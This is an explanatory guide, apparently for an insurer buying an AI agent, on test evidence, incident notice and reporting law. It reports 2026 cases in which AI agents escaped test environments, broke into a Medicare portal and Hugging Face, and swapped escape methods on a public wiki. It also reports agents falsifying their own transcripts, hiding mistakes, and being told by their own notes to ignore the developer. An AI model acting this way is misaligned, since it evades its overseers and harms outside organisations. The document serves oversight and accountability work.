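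As first published in 2025, AIUC-1 included guardrails against the use of an agent for cyberattacks among its requirements on society. An auditor checks these safeguards, so an AIUC-1 certificate isn't evidence of the model's capability or propensity.

The certificate is still worth having because it covers the software firm's product, while a system card covers only the developer's model. The insurer should ask for the full audit report and check which version of the agent the auditor examined and which tools it was connected to. If the report doesn't include an offensive capability test, the insurer should assume nobody did one for the certificate.

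### When the test itself is a hazard

A faulty test environment can let a model attack a real organisation, as happened several times in 2026. A buyer that asks for more testing should therefore also ask how the testers contain the model.

Irregular ran capture-the-flag exercises for OpenAI that were supposed to have no internet access, but OpenAI says a configuration mistake left a connection open. According to a commentary in SC Media, the fictional target in one exercise had the same name as a real website, and the model broke into the real site while treating it as part of the exercise. Irregular later traced the incidents its customers had publicly disclosed to the same problem in one test scenario, according to the same commentary. Irregular fixed the problem and notified the affected parties. It has since described further work on documenting its set-ups, sharing evidence and rechecking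 its environments.

Irregular has a commercial interest in describing the problem as one mistake, though a single fault could plausibly explain similar accidents. If Irregular is right, the disclosures are weaker evidence about the individual developers than they first appeared, and a buyer that had switched from one of Irregular's customers to another would have gained no protection against this fault.

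The shared fault doesn't explain the Hugging Face breach, which began in OpenAI's own test set-up, or AISI's incident, where internet access was deliberate. The insurer therefore needs to know whether a test was meant to have internet access, how the testers checked that there was no accidental access, and what would stop a model from connecting on its own.

A containment fault can also make the test score wrong. A model that attacks a real website may never reach the practice target and so score too low, while one that finds a published solution online will score too high. If the software firm has sent the insurer a result from a faulty environment, the insurer needs to know about the fault even if the model never touched an outside system.

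Developers have begun to tighten their tests. Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that Anthropic has temporarily stopped many evaluations that give models internet access, and that it monitors web-search tests in real time. Anthropic also recommends that developers document how they configured each test so that others can reproduce it.

### A record of every run

The SC Media commentary proposes a similar record for a different purpose, which is to find out later whether a faulty set-up affected a particular test. For each run, the evaluator would keep:

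- the date and the version of the test environment
- the network access the model really had, whatever its instructions said
- the list of permitted targets
- the model version and the safeguards that were on
- whether other customers' tests shared the environment
- a reference to the stored logs

The commentary combines this record with two contract rights. The first is the right to be notified of any serious fault in an environment that the customer's tests used, even if the evaluator discovered the fault during someone else's test. A useful notice would specify which runs were affected, which control failed, whether the model had contacted outside systems, and what evidence the evaluator hadn't yet examined.

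The second right lets the customer ask the evaluator to check whether any of its past runs used the faulty configuration and report the result. An evaluator that hasn't prepared for this may be unable to do it, for example because it deleted the logs or changed a setting without recording which tests used it.

These are one commentator's suggestions, not an industry standard, and they assume the buyer hired the evaluator. In the insurer's case, the evaluator's customer is usually the model developer, so news of a fault has to pass through the evaluator, the developer and the software firm before it reaches the insurer. Any of those three could decide the fault was too minor to mention.

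Suppose Irregular tested a model in March, the developer printed the result in its system card, and the software firm sent the card to the insurer in May. If Irregular finds a fault in September, it can tell the developer which runs the fault affected. The developer can correct the card but may not know that the insurer has a copy. The software firm does know, so it is the right company to promise the insurer a correction. To keep that promise, the firm needs a similar one from the developer, or it has to check the card regularly for changes.

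### Questions on evidence

The insurer should first ask who tested the model and who chose the tests. A sufficient answer is one in which the software firm names the tester, says whether the tester used its own methods or reviewed the developer's, and supplies the tester's report if there is one. "Independently validated by leading experts" is evasive because the insurer can't tell who the experts were or what they validated.

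The insurer also needs to know who paid for the test, whether the tester does other business with the developer, who selected the staff the tester interviewed, and who could edit or block the tester's report. A tester with a conflict of interest may still have done good work, so an answer that discloses a conflict is better than a bare assurance of independence. If the software firm doesn't know, it should ask the developer and pass on the reply, even if the reply is a refusal.

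The insurer should then ask what the tester or developer withheld. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from the Canadian government's ISED, recommends that evaluators be open by default and disclose enough for readers to judge a test's quality and limits. Some secrecy about attack methods is reasonable. To answer sufficiently, the software firm should list the kinds of information left out, explain why, and say whether the omissions affect the conclusions. It is not enough for the firm to say that the full report is confidential if it won't describe what the report covers. The firm could also offer to show the insurer more under a confidentiality agreement.

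A good answer about containment includes who built the test environment, when someone last tried to break out of it, and who was watching the runs and could stop them. If the developer used an environment that was found to be faulty in 2026, the vendor should say whether the results it is offering came from that environment and whether anyone has repeated the tests. A general statement that the problem has since been fixed leaves the old results in doubt.

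Finally, the insurer should ask whether someone will tell it if a result is corrected or withdrawn. A sufficient answer names the person who will do so, sets a deadline in days and covers faults that an evaluator finds in another customer's tests. The software firm should also keep a list of the results it has sent to the insurer, so that it knows which documents may need correcting. If the firm replies that it publishes updates on its website, the insurer would have to keep checking the site and work out which of its documents had changed.

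## What counts as an incident and when notice is due

An agent incident occurs when an agent acts outside its authorised scope and the action touches a real system, account or person. If a contract promises notice of "incidents" without defining them, the vendor can decide afterwards what the word covers. The insurer and the software firm should therefore agree on both parts of this definition in advance.

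An agent's action is within its authorised scope only if both the company running the agent and the owner of the system it acts on permit it. The plumbing firm lets anyone use its booking page, but the insurer's agent would exceed its scope by booking visits that no policyholder had asked for. It would also exceed its scope by reading pages that the plumbing firm keeps for its own staff, even if the software firm told it to.

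The second part of the definition excludes misbehaviour confined to testing. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes an unreleased model that added instructions to its own notes, including directions to ignore messages from the developer. OpenAI classes this as misalignment, but the insurer wouldn't need a notice about it because the model affected nobody outside the company. If the insurer's own agent hid a mistake in a claim file, however, that would be an agent incident, because the file is a real record about a real person.

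The definition leaves out the cause because at first nobody may know whether a faulty setting, a hostile email or the model itself was responsible. It also doesn't require harm. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) defines incidents as events that caused or could have caused harm to individuals, property or the environment, so near misses count. The paper's definition suits a reporting system meant to help people learn from patterns, but it is too broad for a buyer. A customer who received a notice for every request the vendor's filters blocked would soon stop reading them.

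### Four borderline cases

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. Before moving on to this weaker target, the agent had tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The failed attempt was also an agent incident if its requests reached the institute's systems, but would have been only a near miss if OpenAI's own filters had stopped them. A target has good reason to want to hear about a failed attempt, because it can then check whether its defences would hold a second time.

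The posts on DseWiki, the dormant German site that OpenAI's agents used as a message board, are harder to classify. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports roughly 17,000 posts under more than 3,700 names. The agents exchanged answers to their tasks and ways to escape their test environment. OpenAI later said it hadn't disclosed the activity because it wasn't a security incident and resembled behaviour the company had already reported, according to NDTV's *Ignored Orders, Concealed Mistakes*. It was still an agent incident, because the agents went beyond OpenAI's controls to write on a real website, and a moderator had to delete the posts. OpenAI's customers also had reason to want to know, because agents were sharing escape methods in public weeks before other agents broke into Hugging Face.

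The Claude model that filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live US government site did not break in. Anyone may use that site, so a clause about unauthorised access might not apply. The insurer's claims form is also open to the public. If an agent under test submitted 20 false claims, staff would waste time on them and the insurer might record losses that never happened. The insurer would want prompt notice so that it could remove the false records.

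In the Medicare case, the agent read parts of internal program files and settings. OpenAI found no evidence that it had accessed personal information, so a notice clause limited to personal data wouldn't have applied. But the agent had made the server carry out its instructions without an account or password, and a criminal could have used the same weakness. A system's owner needs to hear about a weakness like that at once, even if the agent read nothing sensitive.

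The insurer would want immediate notice in any of these cases if the agent had touched its systems or used its data, logins or name. That includes a case where its own agent broke into the plumbing firm's systems, because the plumbing firm will ask the insurer for an explanation. For incidents that involve only other organisations, a regular summary is usually enough. An exception is when the model behind the insurer's agent got past a safeguard that the insurer also relies on, because the insurer might want to restrict its agent before the next summary arrives.

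### The Medicare case by date

The agent, an internal OpenAI model without the usual safeguards of a public one, had been asked to research medical spending. It got into the portal between about 4am and 5am on 19 June, Australian eastern time. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) dates the access to 18 June, which was still the date in San Francisco. A contract that sets deadlines in days should therefore name a time zone.

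OpenAI found the intrusion in a review of billions of training and evaluation runs. Its security team had documented the case by 12 August, 54 days after the access. On 10 September, 29 days later, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. The email went to an inbox for security tip-offs from the public, and the agency's security team first saw it at 2.12pm the next day, about 36 hours after it arrived. The team confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator heard about the case nine days after the email.

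The table shows when OpenAI would have had to notify Services Australia under two hypothetical deadlines, using three different meanings of becoming aware of an incident. The first deadline is 72 hours after awareness, a limit that some laws use. The second is six business days, the shorter of two targets that OpenAI announced later that month for its public reports.

| What starts the clock | Date | Due under 72 hours | Due under six business days | The email of 10 September |
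|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent gets into the portal | 19 June | 22 June | 29 June | 80 or 73 days late |
| The security team has documented the case | 12 August at the latest | 15 August | 20 August | 26 or 21 days late |
| OpenAI considers its investigation complete | 8 September (assumed) | 11 September | 16 September | On time |

Counting the deadline from the access itself would be unworkable, because a vendor can't report an intrusion it hasn't found. If the deadline were counted from the end of the investigation, the vendor could postpone it by continuing to investigate. The date in that row is invented, but the reason for the delay is real. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that OpenAI admitted it should have shared preliminary findings sooner instead of waiting to complete its internal investigation.

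12 August, when OpenAI became aware of the incident, is the fairest of the three starting points. But even if OpenAI had reported the incident right at the 72-hour limit, Services Australia would have heard 57 days after the intrusion. A notice deadline can shorten only the 29 days between finding the incident and reporting it. The 54 days before that depended on how well OpenAI monitored its agents and how soon it searched its old records. The insurer therefore needs the answers about monitoring and searches as well as a notice period.

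### Whose knowledge counts as awareness

Someone at a company can know about an incident months before its leaders do. In the wiki case, visitors from OpenAI's network in San Francisco were browsing the site by 21 June, and the agents stopped editing the next day. This suggests that someone at OpenAI had found the posts by 21 June, 76 days before the company publicly acknowledged them on 5 September. OpenAI's leadership learned of them only weeks before the acknowledgement, according to a Reuters report cited in The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. A notice deadline would therefore have started much later if it ran from when leaders learned of the incident rather than from when the first employee did.

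The leaders who handled OpenAI's July response to the Hugging Face breach didn't know that the agents had a message board, although a team had seen activity on it in late May. If the notice period starts only when senior managers know of an incident, a vendor gains time whenever its staff fail to pass on a warning. The insurer should ask for a notice period that starts when any employee or contractor has good reason to believe that an agent has touched an outside system.

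An automatic alert is usually too early a point to start the notice period. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, said that in the review that found the Medicare case, AI flagged material for people to examine. Many of those flags may be wrong. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for developers who build on its models, explains that a flag means only that someone should review what the agent did, and that monitoring can flag legitimate activity or miss real problems.

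But if awareness requires a person to look at the alert, a vendor could delay awareness by leaving alerts unread. A second time limit, on how long an alert may wait for review, would fix this. For example, the vendor could promise to review every alert about an outside system within one working day, and to treat the incident as known from the end of that day if nobody has looked.

Notice to the insurer can also be delayed because each company in the chain has its own deadline. If an evaluator has 72 hours to tell the developer, the developer has 72 hours to tell the software firm, and the firm has 72 hours to tell the insurer, the insurer may hear nine days after the evaluator found out, even if everyone meets their deadline. The software firm can't control how fast the developer works, but it can forward a notice in far less than 72 hours.

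### Whether to wait for certainty

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that the company had delayed because it wanted to understand more of the facts. He said it had learned that "it is better to inform even with partial information", according to Information Age. Nine days later, Lehane gave a different account of OpenAI's practice, saying in The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Singapore’s call for AI incident transparency* that the company contacts an affected organisation immediately "when we're confident that we've identified something". He didn't commit to a deadline and said OpenAI was waiting to see whether Singapore's government would set one.

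The two statements are compatible if Lehane meant confidence that an incident had happened and Kwon meant partial information about its details. OpenAI could be sure that its agent had entered the portal without knowing every file it had read. But a company can also take "confident" to mean sure of the cause, the consequences and its legal position, which is close to what delayed the Medicare notice. The insurer should ask any vendor that uses the word "confident" what it has to be confident about before it gives notice.

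There are good reasons to want some certainty before sending notice. Services Australia took from Friday afternoon to Tuesday to check OpenAI's email, with analysts working overnight. A mistaken notice would have taken much of the same effort to check. The insurer might suspend its agent while it investigated, leaving policyholders waiting for a person to answer. If several notices turned out to be wrong, its staff would probably take the next one less seriously. Lehane said some governments ask for a deep analysis first, while others want to know as soon as OpenAI does.

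Some of the harm from delay is less visible. The weakness in the Medicare portal stayed open to anyone else who found it. Kwon agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email, so OpenAI could not rely on the agency to notice. Evidence can also disappear. An organisation that kept its web logs for 60 days, for instance, would have deleted the entries for 19 June by 18 August. A notice on 15 August would have left it three days to save them, and by 10 September they would have been gone for more than three weeks.

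A false alarm usually takes a few days of the insurer's staff time, but a late notice can leave the insurer unable to find out what happened. This favours early notice when an agent may have touched the insurer's own systems. The case is weaker when a suspicion involves only a third party, because the insurer could do little with the notice.

### Notice in stages

A vendor can give notice that is both fast and complete by sending it in stages. The first notice goes out quickly, with what the vendor knows and a warning that parts may be wrong. Later notices add facts, correct mistakes or retract the first notice. Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI now notifies the relevant parties immediately and gives them regular updates, which amounts to the same approach.

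In the Medicare case, staged notice could have worked as follows. The first date comes from the 72-hour calculation, and the second is for an assumed update a week later.

| Notice | Date | What OpenAI could have told Services Australia |
|---|---|---|
| First | 15 August | One of its agents appears to have entered the statistics portal on 19 June; which server it contacted; a request to keep all logs; a person to call at any hour |
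| Update | 22 August | How the agent got in, so that the agency could close the gap; which files it had read or created; what OpenAI hadn't yet checked |
| Final | When the investigation ends | The cause, the complete list of files, evidence from OpenAI's logs, and what OpenAI has changed |

The email OpenAI did send contained much of what belongs in the second notice. OpenAI explained how the agent had got in, listed what it had read, mentioned a test file it had created, and offered a briefing with supporting evidence. The main faults were that OpenAI sent the email too late and to the wrong place. If it had arrived four weeks earlier, the agency could have started its checks in August.

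The wording of a first notice also affects how the recipient treats it. OpenAI presented its email as a report of a "security vulnerability", and the agency's head of information security was still telling colleagues about "a potential vulnerability" on 14 September. A busy team might reasonably give a possible weakness lower priority than an actual intrusion. If the vendor believes an agent got in, it should say so in the first line.

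Early notices should go privately to the affected party, because publishing details of an open weakness would help attackers. Jack Nelson, head of security at the software company Ivanti, argues in IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* that this may often mean contacting the people who use the software before making an incident public. The affected party also needs advance warning of any announcement. While preparing their government's response, Australian government staff worried that OpenAI would publish first.

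### What the developers have promised

OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published on 16 September, is a voluntary system for telling the public about misalignment. Any employee can flag a case, and safety and alignment teams then put it on one of three tracks. OpenAI aims to publish a report within six business days if a case is ready for disclosure and within 12 if it needs a minor investigation. These targets apply to public reports and are not a promise to the organisations OpenAI's agents affect.

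The third track, for larger investigations, has no fixed timetable, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*. The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026) reports that this track generally takes complex cases involving third parties and would have included the Hugging Face breach. It would very likely have included the Medicare case too. So neither target generally applies to the incidents that matter most to an outside organisation. OpenAI says it may issue an initial notice before an investigation is complete, but that security, legal and responsible-disclosure obligations can delay the details.

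Fried and Sabin don't say when the six and 12 days begin. If the six days run from an employee's flag, the public should hear within about a week. If they run from the decision that a case is ready for disclosure, the case could first spend months in review without OpenAI missing its target. The first six cases published under the framework were old. According to Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception*, OpenAI had discovered at least two of them on 25 May, 114 days before it published them. Those delays predate the targets, so they are evidence of a backlog and not of how OpenAI will perform now.

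OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* also has a separate process for "critical safety incidents", which includes reporting outside the company. If the software firm tells the insurer that its developer "has an incident disclosure policy", the insurer should ask which policy it means, who receives the reports and whether customers receive them.

Anthropic has publicly promised a shorter notice period. Its head of safeguards, Dave Orr, told the Australian inquiry that the company would notify the country's authorities "within a matter of days, or sooner" if it detected misaligned activity. Anthropic took three days to send its July notices, which is consistent with that promise. But Orr made the promise to a government, so customers can't assume they would be told as quickly.

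Other developers have been slow to tell the public. Fischer and Presta report that Google waited nearly two months to disclose that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside lab's test, and disclosed it only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*, Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI also reported incidents months afterwards. Some affected parties may have received private notice earlier. None of these statements gives a paying customer a deadline in hours or days.

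### How long disclosure has taken

The broadest figures on delay come from the security company Manifold, which keeps a ledger of publicly reported incidents in which agents took harmful actions their operators hadn't intended. By 30 October it listed 59 incidents from July 2025 to September 2026. The median time from an agent's first action to disclosure was 70 days, IT Brew reports. Hal Lonas, chief technology officer of the identity-checking company Trulioo, told IT Brew that a delay that long "might as well be two years".

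Manifold also found that companies fully explained the root cause of only 24% of the incidents and gave the exact model and version for only 12%. Without the model and version, the insurer can't tell whether its own agent runs on the same model. Across the ledger, companies had not fully revealed 92% of what Manifold calls "core details" of an agent's setup, such as its standing instructions and reasoning settings. Some of those details are more useful to researchers than to a buyer, so leaving them out is less worrying than leaving out the root cause.

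The 70 days combine the time a company took to find an incident with the time it took to report it. A company with poor monitoring and a company that withheld what it knew could have the same figure. In the Medicare case, OpenAI had not yet documented the intrusion for about two-thirds of the 83 days before the email. The ledger also measures when the public heard, while a buyer mostly cares about when the affected party heard. Services Australia heard on 10 September, but the public didn't hear until late that month.

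The ledger includes only incidents that became public. Adding cases that companies never found or never disclosed would probably lengthen the delay. Some cases became public only because outsiders discovered them. According to NDTV, OpenAI acknowledged several incidents, including an intrusion into the RubyGems software repository, after third parties had reported them. The median is also a poor guide to how a particular software firm would behave, because there are only 59 incidents and a few developers were responsible for many of the well-known ones.

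Manifold has a commercial reason to draw attention to the problem. Manifold (2026) describes its product as detection and response for AI agents, and announced $8 million in funding for it in March. Buyers who think vendors disclose late and say little are more likely to pay for their own monitoring. Anyone can check the dates against the public disclosures, but Manifold's commercial interest could influence which events it counts as harmful and which details it calls "core", so the median delay is more dependable than the 92%.

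### Questions on notice

The insurer should first find out what triggers a notice. The quickest way is to ask the software firm what it would do in each of the four borderline cases if the insurer's systems had been the target. In a sufficient answer, the firm agrees to report failed attempts that reached the insurer, unwanted posts or forms, and access to any non-public file, whether or not it contains personal data. The firm also says whether the promise covers the developer's research agents or only its own product. "We report all material security incidents" is evasive, because OpenAI could have said the same and still decided that the wiki posts weren't a material incident.

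Next, the insurer should ask when the notice period starts. A good answer specifies whose knowledge of an incident starts it, how long an alert can wait before someone reviews it, and how many hours the firm takes to forward a notice from the developer. If the firm promises notice "promptly after confirmation", the insurer should ask who confirms an incident and what happens if confirmation takes a month. A longer deadline with a clear start can be more useful than a shorter one that the vendor can postpone.

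The vendor should also say which contact it would use. Under its *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy*, OpenAI generally reports flaws in other companies' software through the recipient's own reporting procedure. That is sensible for an ordinary flaw, and it may be why the Medicare email went to a public inbox. For an intrusion by the vendor's own agent, the insurer needs a message to a named security contact, and a phone call if nobody acknowledges it within a few hours. An answer is insufficient if the notice would go only to a status page or to the employee who manages the subscription. The insurer, in turn, has to keep the contact current and have someone on duty at weekends.

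The first notice should give the insurer enough information to act. The insurer can ask the firm for a blank copy of its notice form, which should have space for the time of the event, the systems and accounts involved, the model version, what the agent did, whether it still has access, which logs to keep, and what the firm doesn't know yet. A firm that says it will share "relevant information as appropriate" probably hasn't prepared a form and would have to write one during an emergency.

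Finally, the insurer should ask how often it would receive updates and when they would end. A sufficient answer sets an interval, such as every two days while the agent may still have access and weekly after that, even when there is nothing new to report. The firm should promise a final account of the cause, and a plain correction if the alarm was false. It should also warn the insurer before the firm or the developer publishes anything about the incident. If the firm offers only to "keep customers informed", the insurer could receive one early notice and then hear nothing until the incident is in the news.

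## Whom the law requires a vendor to tell

Suppose an agent that a vendor is testing gets onto one of the insurer's servers and reads its configuration files, which list settings such as which other systems the server connects to. The agent reads no personal data, changes nothing and causes no outage. As with the Medicare portal, the owner would still want to know, so that it could block the route the agent used to get in.

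As of December 2026, the laws below probably do not require the vendor to notify the insurer, though they might require it to notify a regulator. Most AI-specific reporting duties require a developer to inform a public authority. Duties to inform customers mostly apply when an incident involves personal data or disrupts a service.

To cover as many laws as possible, we assume that the vendor trained the model itself and is among the largest developers, and that the insurer does business in Europe, the United States and Australia. If the vendor only builds on another company's model, as the software firm does, several of these laws don't apply to it.

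| Law or official request | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 (most powerful general-purpose models) | "Serious incident" | Without undue delay | AI Office; national authorities where appropriate | In force, with enforcement since August 2026 |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Serious cybersecurity breach; serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 5 days; 15 days | The same authorities | Voluntary, for developers that sign it |
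| EU AI Act, Article 73 (high-risk systems) | "Serious incident" | 15 days, or less for the gravest cases | National authority | High-risk rules postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 |
| GDPR (EU data protection law) | Breach of personal data | Vendor: without undue delay; client: usually 72 hours | The client, which then tells its data protection authority | In force |
| NIS2 (EU cybersecurity directive) | Significant incident at a covered company | Warning in 24 hours, report in 72 | National cyber authority; sometimes customers | In force through national laws |
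| DORA (EU rules on financial firms' IT) | Major IT incident at a financial firm | 4 hours after the firm classes it as major, 24 hours after awareness at most | The firm's own regulator | In force |
| Cyber Resilience Act (EU rules on digital products) | Exploited flaw or severe incident affecting a product's security | Warning in 24 hours, report in 72 | Cyber authorities; the product's users | Reporting duties since September 2026 |
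| California's SB 53 | "Critical safety incident" | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | State authorities | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 | Essentially the same as California's | 72 hours | State authorities | In force from the start of 2027 |
| Australia's planned law | Misaligned behaviour or cyber incidents involving agents | Not yet set | Government; perhaps affected parties | Bill due in 2027 |
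| White House task force's demand | Incidents involving a developer's models | Immediately | Federal officials and those harmed | No stated penalty |
| NIST, NSA and CISA practices | Control incidents and near misses | As early as feasible for public notice | The agencies, affected parties and the public | Voluntary |

### Regulators in Europe

The EU AI Act gives one set of duties to the company that trained a model and another to the company that supplies an agent built on it, as Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Agents Under EU Law*.

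Article 55 requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report "serious incidents" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) points out that lawmakers wrote the definition for AI systems and never adapted it to models. An incident is serious if it leads to a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. "Property" appears to mean physical objects. Read literally, the definition covers neither the Hugging Face breach nor the configuration files.

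The Commission reads the duty more broadly. Its guidelines add serious cybersecurity breaches related to the model, as does the code of practice, which developers can sign to show they comply with the Act. According to The Next Web, the code's five-day and fifteen-day limits start when the developer becomes aware of the incident. Neither the guidelines nor the code binds a court, but the Commission has said it will base its enforcement on the guidelines.

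If the vendor has signed the code, whether it must report the breach involving the configuration files depends on whether the breach was "serious", which the guidelines don't clearly define. Bastians and Herbosch find some signs of seriousness in the Hugging Face case: the model got round controls meant to isolate it from the internet, hundreds of agents took part, and some of them falsified their own transcripts. A single agent that read some settings would show at most the first of these signs. A cautious vendor would report it to the AI Office within five days, while another could reasonably decide that it was too minor, but neither would have to tell the insurer.

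The vendor might also avoid the duty to report if the agent ran on an unreleased model. The Act essentially applies to models on the EU market, and lawyers disagree about how far it covers development and internal use. OpenAI never intended to release the main model in the Hugging Face breach. But agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, and OpenAI released that model on 9 July, while the incident was under way. Bastians and Herbosch think Sol's involvement is the more natural reason for the duty to apply, and that the report then had to cover the internal model too. If a test involved only an unreleased model, the vendor would have a stronger argument that it didn't have to report.

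Developers have not reported every incident. OpenAI told the AI Office about the Hugging Face incident but not about the May intrusion into the RubyGems software repository, and it hasn't said whether it reported the Medicare breach. Bastians and Herbosch suggest that incidents may go unreported partly because the scope of the duty to report is uncertain.

When a developer does report an incident, the authorities may know well before its customers do. OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about their summer incidents before the incidents became public, according to officials cited in The Indian Express's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The AI Office later decided that the documents the companies had volunteered were insufficient and asked for more, according to a Euronews report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

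Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes the AI Office's requests, first issued on 29 August, as legally binding but preliminary to any formal proceedings, though some coverage calls them an investigation. Constantin (2026) reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents. A vendor that tells the insurer the Act doesn't apply to its research agents may be wrong, but no court has ruled that it does.

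The insurer can do little to force disclosure. The AI Office's general complaints tool does not cover the duties of general-purpose model developers, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). Companies that build on someone else's model can use a separate channel, so the software firm could complain if it suspected that the developer had failed to report an incident or withheld information the Act entitles the firm to.

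The Act's other incident duty, in Article 73, covers suppliers of high-risk systems. Nannini and colleagues note that a customer-service agent can become high-risk if it feeds into some insurance decisions. The Act's list names pricing and risk assessment in life and health insurance, so an agent that handles burst pipes is probably outside it. If the insurer used a high-risk agent, it would have to tell the supplier immediately about any serious incident it identified. Article 73 does not require the supplier to tell the insurer about such incidents, though the supplier must inform users when it corrects a system that breaks the Act's requirements.

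### American states and the Hugging Face breach

California's SB 53 requires large developers to report "critical safety incidents", a term with four categories. LawAI, a legal research institute, sets them out in recommendations for amending the law:

- theft of a model's weights, if it causes death or bodily injury
- loss of control of a model, if it causes death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage
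- deception by a model to get round its developer's controls, if it shows a materially increased catastrophic risk

California officials said the Hugging Face breach did not meet the threshold for mandatory reporting, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from the AI governance research organisation GovAI. The law's wording suggests the likely reason. The breach injured nobody and fell far short of the catastrophic figures, which rules out the first three categories. The fourth is closer because some of the agents falsified their transcripts, but it applies only if this behaviour materially increased the risk of a catastrophe, and LawAI argues that a developer can't judge that with confidence.

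SB 53 applies only to incidents involving models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and LawAI says public data doesn't settle whether the main model in the breach was that large. LawAI wants the reporting duty to cover all of a large developer's models, because smaller ones will soon be more capable than today's largest.

If the agent only read the insurer's configuration files, SB 53 would not require the vendor to tell anyone. From the start of 2027, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 will shorten the deadline to 72 hours, but this won't help the insurer if the incident isn't reportable. Fischer and Presta report that both laws use essentially the same definition as SB 53, and that no breakout so far has clearly met it.

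SB 53 and the RAISE Act also impose duties only on model developers, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. The software firm would have no duty to the states under either law, even if its own agent had read the files. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) argue that New York should collect reports from the whole supply chain, partly because developers can't monitor their open-weight models. They would judge risk by an agent's autonomy, tools and setting, as well as by the computing power used to train its model.

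An executive order directs California officials to recommend amendments to the state's law, including a definition that covers loss-of-control incidents like the Hugging Face breach. LawAI proposes requiring developers to report a model's escape from their controls, or a cyberattack it carries out on its own, even if no harm follows. That would probably cover an agent that broke out of its test environment to read the configuration files. LawAI would also require developers to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting such incidents, so that they couldn't avoid reporting by not looking.

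### The buyer

The insurer's right to be told is clearest when an incident involves personal data. Under Article 33(2) of the GDPR, a processor (a company that handles personal data on a client's behalf) must tell the client about a breach without undue delay after becoming aware of it, but the law sets no limit in hours. The client must then usually tell its data protection authority within 72 hours, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed extending that period to 96 hours. European data protection authorities treat the client as aware once the processor has told it, so a slow vendor also delays notice to the authority.

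California similarly requires a company that maintains someone else's personal information to tell the owner immediately after discovering that an unauthorised person has acquired it.

If no personal data was involved, the vendor has no duty under either law, but it needs to check this before relying on it. Configuration files often contain an administrator's name or email address, which is personal data under the GDPR. Even if they do, the vendor could argue that Article 33(2) covers only data it handles for the insurer, not files a research agent took from a server the insurer runs itself.

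The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) puts the reporting duty mainly on the insurer. Unless it is small, an EU insurer must report major IT incidents to its own regulator. DORA also requires the insurer's contract with a vendor to make the vendor help when an incident is related to its service. If the service supports a critical or important function, the contract must also require the vendor to report to the insurer, for example by giving notice of anything that might materially affect its ability to deliver the service.

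The vendor could say that neither term applies because a research agent's visit to a server has nothing to do with the customer-service product. If the insurer does find out, it has to decide whether the incident was major. One test is whether there was successful, malicious and unauthorised access to systems behind critical services that might lead to data losses. It is hard to say whether access is "malicious" when nobody told the agent to break in, and the insurer may have only 24 hours to decide.

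NIS2 can apply to vendors directly. It covers cloud providers, and software sold as an online service can count as cloud computing, though the law doesn't name AI companies as a group. Small companies are mostly exempt. A provider must warn its national authority within 24 hours if an incident is significant, meaning that it causes, or could cause, severe disruption or financial loss for the provider, or considerable damage to others. The provider must also tell customers, where appropriate, if the incident is likely to harm the service they receive.

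Reading the configuration files probably wouldn't be significant, because the vendor's service kept running and the insurer suffered no obvious damage. It could be significant if the files contained a password to something more important. Even then, the vendor would owe notice to the authority before it clearly owed any to the insurer, because the insurer's service hadn't suffered.

The Cyber Resilience Act covers products with digital elements, such as software that the customer installs. An agent that runs entirely in the vendor's cloud is mostly outside it. Manufacturers of covered products must report actively exploited flaws and severe incidents, and inform the users affected.

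In the configuration-file case, the flaw that let the agent in may be in another company's server software. That company would then have to report it, if it heard about the break-in, and the agent's vendor would not. The Act's definition of an actively exploited flaw also requires a "malicious actor", which raises the same question as DORA about an agent that acted without instructions.

In May, NIST, the US standards agency, held a workshop attended by more than 400 people. The workshop identified a need for stronger contract provisions on incident notice and vendors' responsibilities, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*.

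### An affected party with no contract

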